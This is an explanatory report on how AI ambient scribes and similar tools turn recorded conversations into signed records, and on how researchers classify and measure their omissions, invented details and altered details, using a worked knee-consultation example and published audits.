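# Measuring omissions and invented details in AI summaries of high-stakes conversations

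## How AI tools turn a conversation into a signed record

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. A doctor or nurse reads, corrects and signs the draft, which then goes in the patient's file as the signer's own account of the visit. Police forces, social-work departments, courts and companies use similar tools for their own paperwork. The drafts sometimes leave out something important, get it wrong, or include something nobody said. Researchers have begun to measure how often these mistakes happen, how much harm they could do and how many of them people catch before signing. Most of this research is in medicine.

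*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) cites an estimate that clinicians spend nearly two hours on documentation for every hour with patients. Dictation software reduced the typing but left doctors to compose the note, which an ambient scribe now does for them. In *AI Scribes in Health Care*, Leung (2025) describes this change using a three-stage scheme from the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera and colleagues. In the first stage, people write the record with the help of dictation and templates. In the second, software turns the conversation into a summary and a person finishes it. In the third, software documents on its own and needs human help only with exceptions. Leung puts health care in the second stage, where a person still reads every draft.

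### From the microphone to the file

In an imaginary consultation, a woman of 61 sees her general practitioner (GP) about a sore knee. While describing it, she mentions that she stopped her blood-pressure tablets, amlodipine, two weeks ago because her ankles swelled. The GP examines the knee, takes her blood pressure, says the cause is probably osteoarthritis and suggests paracetamol. The GP also tells her to restart the amlodipine at 5 mg instead of her old 10 mg and to come back in four weeks.

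*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of these tools in dentistry and wider health care, divides what happens next into five steps. First, a microphone records the two voices. It picks up only sound, so if the GP presses the knee without mentioning it, the recording contains nothing about the examination. Speech-recognition software then converts the recording into a transcript that shows who said what.

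In the third step a large language model, a program trained on great quantities of text to predict the next word, receives the transcript and drafts a note in a set format. One of the most common formats is the SOAP note, which the American physician Lawrence Weed introduced in the 1960s. Its four letters stand for its four parts:

| Part | What belongs there | From the knee consultation |
|---|---|---|
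| Subjective | What the patient reports | Knee pain; stopped amlodipine two weeks ago because of swollen ankles |
| Objective | What the clinician measures or observes | Blood pressure 158/94; knee tender on the inner side |
| Assessment | What the clinician thinks is wrong | Probable osteoarthritis; raised blood pressure off treatment |
| Plan | What happens next | Paracetamol; restart amlodipine at 5 mg; review in four weeks |

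People do not talk in this order. The remark about the tablets came in the middle of a story about a knee, and the model has to pick it out, treat it as important and put it under the right heading. Transcription requires fidelity to the words, as O'Kane and colleagues point out, whereas drafting requires judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out. Some products also give the model parts of the patient's existing file, so a statement in the draft may come from last year's record rather than today's conversation.

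Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, warns clinicians against treating the draft as a direct record of the encounter. The draft results from several conversions, from sound to digital data to text to note. In the sequence above, the language model receives the transcript but not the sound. If the speech recogniser wrote "fifteen" where the GP said "five", the model could only infer the error from context.

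The fourth step is human review and approval. O'Kane and colleagues summarise one comparison of products in which the draft for a 15-minute encounter took about a minute. The GP reads the draft, perhaps immediately or at the end of the morning, corrects any errors, adds anything missing and approves the result.

Hospitals describe this step similarly, with a signature marking approval. At the Amsterdam hospital OLVG, Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe a model that drafts a structured note "that the clinician reviews and signs". *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, on the Cleveland Clinic's adoption of a scribe, also describes clinicians reviewing, editing and signing the draft. Even if the wording stays the same, signing turns the machine's draft into the clinician's professional statement.

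In the fifth step, the approved note goes into the patient's file. With many products, the GP has to copy and paste it. The note may then be the only remaining record of the consultation. Products differ in how long they keep the audio and transcript, and O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but it also prevents anyone from later checking the note against what was said.

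Most people who later use the note were not in the room. A different GP sees the woman in four weeks, a pharmacist queries the dose, a cardiologist reads a referral, and an insurer or a court may ask for the file years later. The scribe often produces documents for these readers too. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, lists patient letters, referrals and discharge letters among the outputs. If all these documents draw on one faulty transcript, the same wrong dose can appear in three of them, and a later reader may take their agreement as confirmation.

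### The same steps outside medicine

Police forces can buy software that drafts an officer's report from body-worn camera audio. The best-known product is Draft One, from the camera maker Axon. The officer edits and signs the draft, and prosecutors and defence lawyers then work from it. In social work, tools such as Magic Notes record a home visit or an assessment interview and draft the case note or fill in the assessment form. Courts and tribunals use speech recognition to transcribe hearings, and some systems also summarise them. Meeting assistants built into Microsoft Teams, Zoom and similar programs write minutes and list who agreed to do what.

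In each case, AI tools transcribe the audio and draft a record from the transcript, but the set format and the last step differ. A police report has a named author who may have to defend it under oath. Meeting minutes often go out to everyone who attended without anyone signing them.

### Omissions, invented details and altered details

An omission is a relevant fact that the conversation established but the record leaves out. Suppose the draft describes the sore knee at length but does not mention the amlodipine. The next doctor will assume that the patient has been taking it all along, and may respond to the high reading by adding a second drug.

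An invented detail is a statement in the record with no basis in the conversation, such as "lungs clear" when the GP never listened to the woman's chest. Many sources call this a hallucination or a fabrication.

An altered detail is something that was said but recorded wrongly. O´Kane and colleagues give an example from orthodontics, in which a patient had to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day and a speech-recognition system wrote at least ten minutes. Glauser (2026), in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, reports two more from a Toronto geriatrician, Nihal Haque. His AI scribe recorded that a patient from Iran was from Iraq, and that another patient, who had two drinks a week, did not drink. None of these errors would look odd to a reader who had not heard the conversation. O´Kane and colleagues count the facemask error as a hallucination, but labels vary, so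 one study's figure for "hallucinations" may include mistakes that another study puts in a different category.

The three types of error involve two separate properties of a record, faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the degree to which the conversation supports the record's contents. To test it, a reviewer looks in the transcript for the basis of each statement in the note. Completeness is the degree to which the record includes what matters in the conversation. To test it, the reviewer identifies the important points in the transcript and checks whether each one appears in the note.

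A note can score well on faithfulness and badly on completeness, or the reverse. "Patient seen about knee pain" is faithful but too incomplete to be useful. A note that includes everything in the table above, plus a penicillin allergy the patient does not have, is complete but dangerous. An altered detail lowers both scores. For example, if the note gives the new dose as 10 mg, that dose has no support in the conversation, and the correct one is missing. A faithfulness score alone is therefore of little use to a buyer, because a developer can raise it by making the software write less.

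Completeness is harder to define than faithfulness, because somebody has to decide which details matter. A word-for-word transcript leaves nothing out, but no busy doctor would read it. Checking faithfulness seems to be more a matter of looking things up, but some cases are awkward. If the model took "amlodipine 10 mg" from last year's file, a reviewer who has only the transcript will mark it as invented when it is actually out of date.

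### How many clinicians use them

Estimates of use vary widely, largely because they measure different things. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 28% of US physicians reported using AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. That category is broader than ambient scribes, since it would include a doctor who types rough notes into a chatbot to tidy them up.

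Counts of institutions are much higher. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* finds that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using records software from Epic, the country's largest supplier, had adopted an ambient tool by June 2025. A hospital counted as an adopter if its health system had installed such a tool or was still installing one. The evidence for 2026 is weaker. The market-research firm Eliciting Insights polled executives at 120 US health systems and found that 68% had adopted AI for clinical note-taking, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026).

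Clinicians who have the software may use it for only a minority of visits. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that one large academic health system gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to a scribe in January 2025, and that by the end of March they had used it for 20.1% of visit notes.

Estimates of how many British GPs use ambient scribes vary widely. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 GPs in August 2025 through Doctors.net.uk, a professional network, and found that 14% were using them. Weeks later, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 GPs recruited through a market-research company and found that 40% were using scribes and another 23% had used one and stopped. Use cannot have nearly tripled in that time. The second sample was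 younger and more male than the workforce, but that doesn't explain the gap, because weighting by sex and role raised the figure to 43% and age made little difference to use. More likely, the two panels attract different doctors.

A comparison within one panel is safer. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of the same Doctors.net.uk panel, in which 212 of 1,004 GPs (21%) said they used AI for real-time notes during consultations. The wording of the question had changed, so the rise from 14% is approximate. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, which draws on a 2025 survey with the Royal College of General Practitioners, lends some support to the lower range. Of the 597 GPs who named their AI tasks, 57% used it for documentation and note-taking, or about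 16% of all 2,108 respondents.

Even regular users do not always turn the scribe on. In Derksen and colleagues' sample, current users reported using it in 60% of their consultations on average, with answers ranging from 5% to 100%.

### The claim that review makes errors tolerable

Doctors who defend ambient scribes mostly argue that errors in a draft are tolerable because a person checks every draft before it becomes the record. Glauser heard this argument from Canadian physicians after the Auditor General of Ontario reported that all 20 scribe systems approved through the province's procurement process had made at least one error in testing. The physicians objected that the tests left out the doctor's review. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, added that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had improved since. He compared the scribe to dictation, which doctors have always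 had to read over. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared it to a medical student who writes notes for a supervisor to correct.

Derksen and colleagues report that when NHS England told GPs in June 2025 to stop using AI scribes that did not meet its standards, it reiterated that liability lies with the individual user or the practice.

This defence assumes both that doctors are responsible for the notes they sign and that their review catches errors. Regulators can make a doctor fully answerable for a note, but the doctor can still miss what is wrong with it. Review protects the woman with the sore knee only if her GP reads the draft closely, remembers what she said and notices the discrepancy, quite possibly with the next patient waiting.

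Comparisons with dictation and with supervising a student are of limited help. A doctor who dictates remembers the sentences they just composed and can notice a wrong word, but the wording of an AI scribe's draft is new to its reader. A supervisor can ask a student whether the patient really said something, but an AI draft has no human author to ask. Omissions are also hard to notice because they leave no faulty sentence on the page.

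Haque told Glauser that he always reviews his scribe's output, and that he corrected the errors about Iraq and the alcohol immediately. So review catches some errors, but a doctor can't report the ones he missed. To find those, somebody has to compare signed notes with the recordings, or put errors into drafts on purpose and count how many remain after review.

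## How details are lost, altered or invented

When a draft contains both a wrong drug name and a made-up chest examination, the wrong name usually comes from speech recognition and the examination from the drafting step. An auditor has to distinguish between these steps, because someone who checks a note only against the transcript will miss every error already in the transcript.

### Misheard words

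Researchers usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of words it substitutes, inserts or drops, divided by the number of words spoken. If the GP says "do not restart the ten milligram tablets", dropping "not" gives the same error rate as dropping "the", one word in seven, or 14%. Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, points out that a transcript with 95% of its words right can still have one drug in place of another. Behling's alternative measure counts errors only on a fixed list of 19,373 terms for drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. It would count the swapped drug as an error, but probably not the missing "not".

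The errors that matter most to patients often involve words like these. A 2026 review, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, finds that clinically significant mistakes persist in drug names, measurements, negation, and left versus right. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, gave "do" and "don't" as an example in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*.

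The software also has to work out who is speaking. Kuhn notes that if it gets this wrong, the clinician's question can become the patient's statement, so "Any chest pain?" turns into a report of chest pain. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes a related error, in which software attributes the patient's complaint to the doctor and the note presents it as a clinical finding.

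Most transcript errors do not reach the note. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested scribes on simulated visits and found an average of 13.9 errors per transcript on the four platforms that produced transcripts. An average of 19.5% of those errors carried over into the note. Multiplying each platform's average error count by its average carryover rate gives roughly one to six inherited errors per note. The language model can repair a garbled drug name from context, or leave out the passage that contains it. It is much less likely to catch a wrong dose that is also a common one.

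### Text with no speech behind it

Some speech recognisers write whole sentences that nobody spoke. The best-known evidence comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which tested OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on 13,140 short interview recordings. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group. The team transcribed the recordings in April 2023 and again in May, because invented text tended to change from one run to the next. They then checked by hand the cases where the two versions differed and contained more text than the human transcript.

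Researchers confirmed invented text in transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcription run added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about sticks dipped in egg wash. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers classed as harmful, such as violence, a false health condition or a made-up relative.

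Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the control recordings. Pauses may explain much of the difference, since non-vocal stretches took up 41% of the aphasia recordings and 15% of the controls. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that Whisper works partly like a chatbot's language model, producing likely text when the audio provides little information. Several of the invented passages included thanks for watching, which would fit training on online video.

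The 1.4% is probably too low for that version of Whisper, because the method missed any invention that came out the same twice. It is also out of date, because Whisper invented text in only 12 of the 187 recordings when the researchers retested them in December 2023, after an update. They found no inventions when they ran the same recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favored the other services.

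*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, found invented text in at least 0.9% of Whisper's transcripts. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 53 came from speakers with aphasia. The transcripts are from October 2023, before the update.

Newer studies have mostly used recordings with no speech, where any text is an invention. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such clips. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.88% for the same version on a different set, and reduced it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*). *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026)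 reports that four rival systems produced text for 25% to 36% of noise-only files, so the fault no longer looks specific to OpenAI.

These figures are not comparable with the 1.4%, which came from recordings of people talking. They also overstate the risk for a product that filters out silence before transcription. But consultations contain long stretches without speech, for instance while a GP examines a knee. Mei and colleagues cite a 2024 Associated Press report that Nabla, a medical transcription tool built on Whisper, had transcribed more than seven million doctor visits.

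### Selecting, inferring and filling blanks

Even with a perfect transcript, a language model must leave out more when it writes a shorter note. Anderson and colleagues tested five platforms, and the one with the shortest notes, averaging 271 words, had an omission rate of 34.1%. The other four wrote 446 to 516 words and had omission rates of 13.3% to 18.7%. Brevity may not fully explain the difference, because the platform with the shortest notes also had the highest rate of incorrect statements.

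A longer note can still omit details that a clinician would record. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared therapists' notes on 45 rehabilitation sessions with notes that language models wrote from the transcripts. The therapists wrote about one word for every thirteen spoken, and the models' notes contained about twice as many statements as theirs. But of the therapists' statements that the transcript supported, three models' drafts included only 45%, 50% and 64%. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the matching.

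A fixed template creates the opposite risk, that a language model will add details nobody mentioned. Suppose the template has a line for allergies and nobody mentioned allergies during the visit. The line should say "not discussed" or be left blank. But the model tends to produce the text that usually follows such a heading, which in many medical notes is "no known allergies".

The evidence for this explanation is indirect but suggestive. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff after a 16-week trial at an Australian hospital service. Of the 43 who replied, 47% had seen invented content, including drug allergies, weight, blood pressure, smoking status and living arrangements, which are all standard items on a medical form. Examinations are a standard item too, and *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and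 colleagues, 2026) found scribes writing up telephone calls as though the doctor had physically examined the patient.

A scribe can also record an inference as fact. One of Andrews's patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded her as vegetarian. A doctor in the Australian trial complained that the software had "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Others said it gave too much weight to minor problems or removed the dates of events.

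Changes of mind are difficult to summarise because the transcript contains both versions. If the GP suggests ibuprofen, remembers the patient's swollen ankles and switches to paracetamol, the model has to treat the first suggestion as cancelled. Fox and colleagues report a case in which two products recorded a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly withdrawn it.

Summaries can also omit doubt. Dropping "probably" from "probably osteoarthritis" turns a tentative diagnosis into a firm one. One GP told Blease and colleagues that the notes "don't capture the uncertainty and art of general practice".

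### What nobody says aloud

Some information is lost because no one says it aloud. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a 2026 study, GPs often had to add physical examination findings by hand because they had not spoken them in enough detail during the visit. What doctors do say may also be too vague for the record. A consultant in the Australian trial explained that patients get a general outline of a scan result, whereas their GP needs the precise terms.

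Hossain and colleagues found that 475 of the 862 statements in the therapists' notes (55%) had no support in the transcript, based on a majority vote of five language models. All five models agreed that support was missing for only 225 statements (26%), so the true share is uncertain. Many of the 475 statements concerned things therapists see or measure, such as how a patient walks or how much help they need. A better language model could not recover these details from the audio.

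Video could recover some details that an AI scribe misses when it works from sound alone. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) asked ten pharmacists to act out 110 interviews about a patient's medicines while wearing Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses that recorded video. The team built a scribe on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model, refined its instructions on ten of the recordings, then tested it on the other 100, first with video and sound and then with sound alone. They compared 2,160 details with a record made by pharmacists.

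| | Video and sound | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| All details correct | 98% | 81% |
| Medicine name correct | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form correct | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions correct | 99% | 91% |
| Omissions | 10 | 358 |
| Incorrect statements | 36 | 52 |

The largest gain was in strength and form, which are printed on the box but seldom read out. The reason for taking each medicine was 99% correct either way, presumably because the patient had to explain it in words.

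The test favoured video because every simulated patient had the boxes to hand, the labels were new, the lighting was good and the researchers had tuned the instructions for video. Incorrect statements fell from 52 to 36 with video, but the drop was not statistically significant. The scribe still got nine dates of birth wrong with video, recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg and entered an allergy to prawns as no known allergies.

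The count of 358 omissions also depends on what the researchers compared the notes with. They counted a strength visible on the box as missing if the note left it out, even if nobody had said it aloud. In that case, a reviewer with only the transcript would not have known about it.

### Which patients get worse records

The evidence of unequal performance is strongest for speech recognition. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes a 2020 study of five companies' recognisers, in which the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Mei and colleagues tested six services on people with and without aphasia, and all six did 6 to 10 percentage points worse on people with aphasia. The average error rate was 11.7% for anomic aphasia, a mild form in which people struggle to find words, and 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe form. Whisper ranked third of the six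 services on the mild form and last on the severe one, so a buyer who relied on the overall average could choose a poor service for the patients who need the most help.

There is less evidence about finished notes. UW Medicine (2026) describes a study in which Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. Raters scored each note out of 50 without knowing whether a human or an AI had written it. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports average scores of 43.8 for humans and 20.3 for AI on a visit with background noise, and 42.2 and 34.8 on a visit where doctor and patient wore masks. The humans worked from the same recordings, so they did not have the advantage of being in the room. But the study included only one noisy visit and one masked visit, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the sound from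 that of the medical problem. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the five visits included accented speech, and its effect is hard to isolate for the same reason.

Clinicians also associate errors with some of the same conditions. Of the 141 GPs using scribes in Blease and colleagues' survey, 38% said errors were more common when several people were in the room, 35% when the patient had a complex history, 31% when the patient's main language was not English and 21% when the patient had impaired speech. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found no difference in summary quality by age, background or education, but it found worse summaries for patients who switched between languages.

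Interpreters' mistakes can also end up in AI-written notes. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scripted five consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes and recorded them with two AI scribes. One scribe's notes repeated 11 of the mistakes and the other's repeated 12. Most of these misreported what the patient said: the first scribe repeated 8 of the 10 mistakes of this kind, and the second repeated all 10. They repeated only 3 and 2 of the 10 mistakes that misreported the clinician.

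A doctor who speaks no Spanish hears only the interpreter's version, and so would have little chance of correcting the first kind of error. The scribe sometimes did better. In one case the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, but one product recorded it, apparently from the original Spanish.

*Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 framework for evaluating scribes, notes that most published evaluations have involved English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. An average from such studies gives little indication of how scribes perform in a noisy clinic or a consultation in two languages.

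### Sorting the errors

To compare products, auditors need to put errors into classes. Several later audits use a scheme from Hose and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, define its four classes of scribe error, which look like this when applied to the knee consultation:

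| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Key information is missing | Nothing about the stopped amlodipine |
| Addition | The note contains inappropriate or irrelevant extra information | "Lungs clear", when nobody listened to her chest |
| Wrong output | The note gives incorrect information | Amlodipine at 10 mg instead of 5 mg |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is correct but does not suit the clinical context | A long account of her journey to the surgery |

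The first three classes roughly match omissions, invented details and altered details. The fourth covers clutter, which may be faithful to the conversation. It overlaps with the second, because "addition" includes irrelevant as well as invented information. Two careful reviewers could therefore put the journey to the surgery in different classes.

The wrong dose can be counted as one error or two. The scheme would class it as one wrong output, but an altered detail lowers both completeness and faithfulness, so it could also count as an omission plus an addition. A reviewer who reads the whole note will probably count one error, while an automatic method that splits the note and the reference into separate statements and looks for matches in both directions will count two.

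One of Rabotin and colleagues' cases fits three classes of error. A patient said in Spanish that she did not hear well and had ringing in her right ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing, and one scribe wrote that she had "no other hearing problems". The note leaves out the hearing loss, adds a denial she never made and contradicts what she said. The researchers counted the case as an interpreter's mistake carried into the note. They calculated that classifying this and similar false denials differently would cut that scribe's total from 11 mistakes to 9.

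Where a detail appears in a note can matter as much as how it is worded. If the patient's report of a swollen knee appears under Objective, a later reader will assume that the GP saw the swelling. The error could be classed as misplaced text because the words are accurate, but the note now contains a finding that nobody made.

Some researchers have added classes for cases like these. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis*, a 2026 study of software that takes medical histories, uses five: omission, unsupported addition, overinterpretation, reversal of a positive or negative finding, and placement in the wrong category. The supposed vegetarian would be an overinterpretation and the denied hearing loss a reversal. But the scheme has no general class for incorrect information, so a 10 mg dose recorded in place of 5 mg has to be classed as an addition,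 an omission or both.

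## Turning errors into rates

A count of errors means little without the length of the note, since seven errors would be a lot for a three-line note and few for a twenty-page report. Researchers mostly use two ratios from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Recall measures completeness, as the share of relevant facts established in the conversation that the note captures. Precision measures faithfulness, as the share of the note's statements that the conversation supports.

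### One note, several rates

Suppose a longer version of the knee consultation establishes 20 relevant facts and the draft captures 15 of them. Recall is 15/20, or 75%. The draft contains 18 statements and the conversation supports 16, so precision is 16/18, or 89%. (There is one more supported statement than captured facts because the draft mentions the woman's bus journey, which is true but irrelevant.)

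The five missing facts are her swollen ankles, how quickly the knee loosens up in the morning, her job, her sister's knee replacement and her fear of needing one herself. The two unsupported statements are "lungs clear" and "no known allergies". Omissions therefore account for five of the seven errors, or 71%.

The 71% depends heavily on what the reviewer considers relevant. Here is the same note under three definitions:

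| What counts as relevant | Relevant facts | Captured | Recall | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything a GP might record | 20 | 15 | 75% | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Anything that could affect diagnosis or treatment | 14 | 12 | 86% | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Only medicines and follow-up | 8 | 7 | 88% | 1 of 3 (33%) |

Precision is 89% in every row, because the definition of relevance does not affect whether the conversation supports a statement. The middle row is also debatable. A GP who would treat a postwoman's knee differently from an office worker's would count her job as relevant, which lowers recall to 80% and raises the omission share to 60%.

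Some researchers combine the two ratios into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The knee note scores 81%. But a note with the two figures swapped, 89% recall and 75% precision, would also score 81%, even though a quarter of its statements would be unsupported.

Many automatic methods take the clinician's own note as the list of relevant facts. Hossain and colleagues explain that this can produce two kinds of false error. If the GP chose not to write down the sister's knee replacement, a draft that mentions it loses precision for a true statement. If the GP wrote down a limp without mentioning it aloud, the draft loses recall for omitting it. Scores also depend on what a measure counts. MedCon counts medical concepts but excludes procedures and activities, which make up most of a therapist's note, so its scores for rehabilitation notes are bound to be low.

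### Choosing the unit

The two invented details in the knee note can yield at least four different rates:

| Unit | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per statement | 2 of 18 statements | 11% |
| Per sentence, if the note has nine sentences | 2 of 9 sentences | 22% |
| Per note | 1 of 1 note with at least one invention | 100% |
| Share of all errors | 2 of 7 errors | 29% |

A share of errors is the easiest of these to misread. If the developer eliminated both inventions, omissions would rise from 71% to 100% of errors, even though the note would omit no more than before. Per-note rates can also mislead, because a note with one small slip counts the same as a note with ten serious ones.

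*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for reported hallucination rates. The tools and tasks differed, but a range that wide is hard to interpret without knowing the unit used for each rate. The choice of unit matters even within one study. In Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes, omissions made up 23.1% of the verified findings and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. The 618 findings included repeats, and the researchers estimate that they represent about 265 distinct errors.

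### From sentences to notes

The 1.47% figure matches the result of Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They tested 18 configurations, changing the instructions or the workflow each time. In each configuration, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 25 notes from transcripts of mock GP consultations, mostly the same 25 each time, for a total of 450 notes.

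The team recruited 50 doctors and paid them £5 per note. Two doctors reviewed each note. They checked whether the transcript supported every sentence in the note, then looked for relevant transcript sentences that the note had left out. They graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. Senior clinicians on the team settled disagreements.

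Of the 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something invented or otherwise unsupported, and 84 of those (44%) were major. The 191 included 82 fabrications and 56 sentences that denied a clinically relevant fact. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had stated. Of the 49,590 transcript sentences, the notes wrongly omitted 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of those (17%) were major.

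All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells an ambient scribe, and the first two configurations used that product's existing instructions. The company therefore had an interest in the result, and its staff made the final decisions on disputed errors.

The 1.47% is also not the error rate of any one tool. One configuration tested whether a second pass by the model could repair deliberately bad notes, another consisted of notes written by clinicians, and another used a different set of consultations. Results varied greatly among the rest, as these four show:

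| Configuration (25 notes each) | Invented sentences | Omitted sentences | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured instructions | 9 | 138 | 24 |
| Model lists the facts before writing the note | 54 | 235 | 47 |
| Fixed fields, first version | 4 | 191 | 61 |
| Fixed fields, with detailed style rules | 3 | 54 | 0 |

Asking the model to list the facts first produced six times as many invented sentences as the structured instructions did. The style rules included instructions to keep quantities and record important negative findings. The clinicians' notes had slightly more inventions than the AI's but fewer omissions.

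A doctor signs whole notes, so a per-note rate would be more useful to her than a per-sentence one. The notes averaged 28.9 sentences (12,999 divided by 450). If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing an invention, 65% of notes would contain none (0.9853 to the power of 28.9) and about 35% would contain at least one. The same calculation gives 17% of notes with at least one major invention.

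Independence here means that every sentence carries the same risk and that one error does not make another more likely. The table contradicts this, because one configuration produced 54 of the 191 invented sentences in only 25 notes. Treating that batch separately, and assuming that errors fell at random within each group, lowers the estimated share of notes with an invented sentence from 35% to about 31%. The true share could be lower still if errors clustered in a few difficult consultations. It cannot be higher than 42%, the share if every invented sentence were in a different note.

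Comparing the two headline percentages is also misleading. The doctors found nine times as many omissions as inventions, but the omission percentage is only a little over twice the invention percentage. This is because omissions were divided by the number of sentences in the transcripts and inventions by the number in the notes, and the transcripts had nearly four times as many.

The omission rate of 3.45% is a share of all transcript sentences, including greetings and small talk that don't belong in a medical note, so it doesn't imply a recall of 96.55%. If only a fifth of the sentences were relevant, the average of 3.8 omissions per note would mean a recall of about 83%.

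Asgari and colleagues conclude that inventions are more likely than omissions to cause harm. The severity grades reasonably support this for a single error, but the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major invention.

The company's marketing omits some of these distinctions. A TORTUS leaflet describes the 450 notes as "450 simulated NHS consultations" and the sentence rates as shares of "note content" and "transcript content". It also advertises a 75% reduction in major hallucinations, which was a fall from four to one across 25 notes.

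### Grading severity

A severity grade rates how much harm an error could do if nobody corrected it. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) asked four doctors to grade errors by seven commercial AI scribes from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Writing a drug's brand name instead of its generic name would be a 2, and an error that could delay a diagnosis would be a 4. The researchers averaged the four grades for each error.

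Omissions were again individually less serious but more numerous. By Draper and colleagues' percentages, about 838 of every 1,000 errors would be omissions, and 44 of those would have an average grade of at least 4. The other 162 would be invented or inaccurate statements, and about 29 of those would be that severe. Omissions therefore made up 60% of the severe errors, even though only 5.3% of omissions were severe.

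To compare products, the researchers added up the grades in two ways. The linear score uses the average grade, *w*, unchanged. The exponential score uses e^*w* − e, where e is about 2.718, so a grade of 1 scores 0, a grade of 2 scores 4.67 and a grade of 5 scores 146.

The choice between linear and exponential scoring can reverse a ranking. Suppose one scribe makes ten negligible errors (grade 2) and another makes a single fatal one. The linear score gives the first 20 and the second 5, so the scribe with the fatal error looks better. The exponential score gives them 47 and 146. Most doctors would presumably prefer the exponential ranking, but no data on actual harm establish how steep the curve should be, and Draper and colleagues acknowledge that exponential weighting is uncommon in medicine.

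Averaging can also hide one doctor's high grade. If three doctors grade an error 2 and the fourth grades it 5, the average is 2.75 and the exponential score is 13. Converting each grade to an exponential score before averaging would give 40.

Doctors disagree about severity partly because they are predicting what someone else will do with the note. If the draft omits the swollen ankles, one doctor may expect the woman to mention them at her next visit, while another may imagine a colleague putting her back on 10 mg of amlodipine. Written criteria reduce this disagreement but don't eliminate it. When a physician on Fox's team graded 20 missing facts on a three-grade scale without seeing the existing grades, 14 matched and the other six differed by one grade.

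Asgari and colleagues also consider likelihood, combining how often an error occurs with how much harm it could do, as safety assessments of medical devices do. Their five-level harm scale accounts for the number of patients affected, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". Elsewhere they use "major" for any error that could change a patient's diagnosis or management. This is a much lower bar, so readers have to check which scale a figure comes from.

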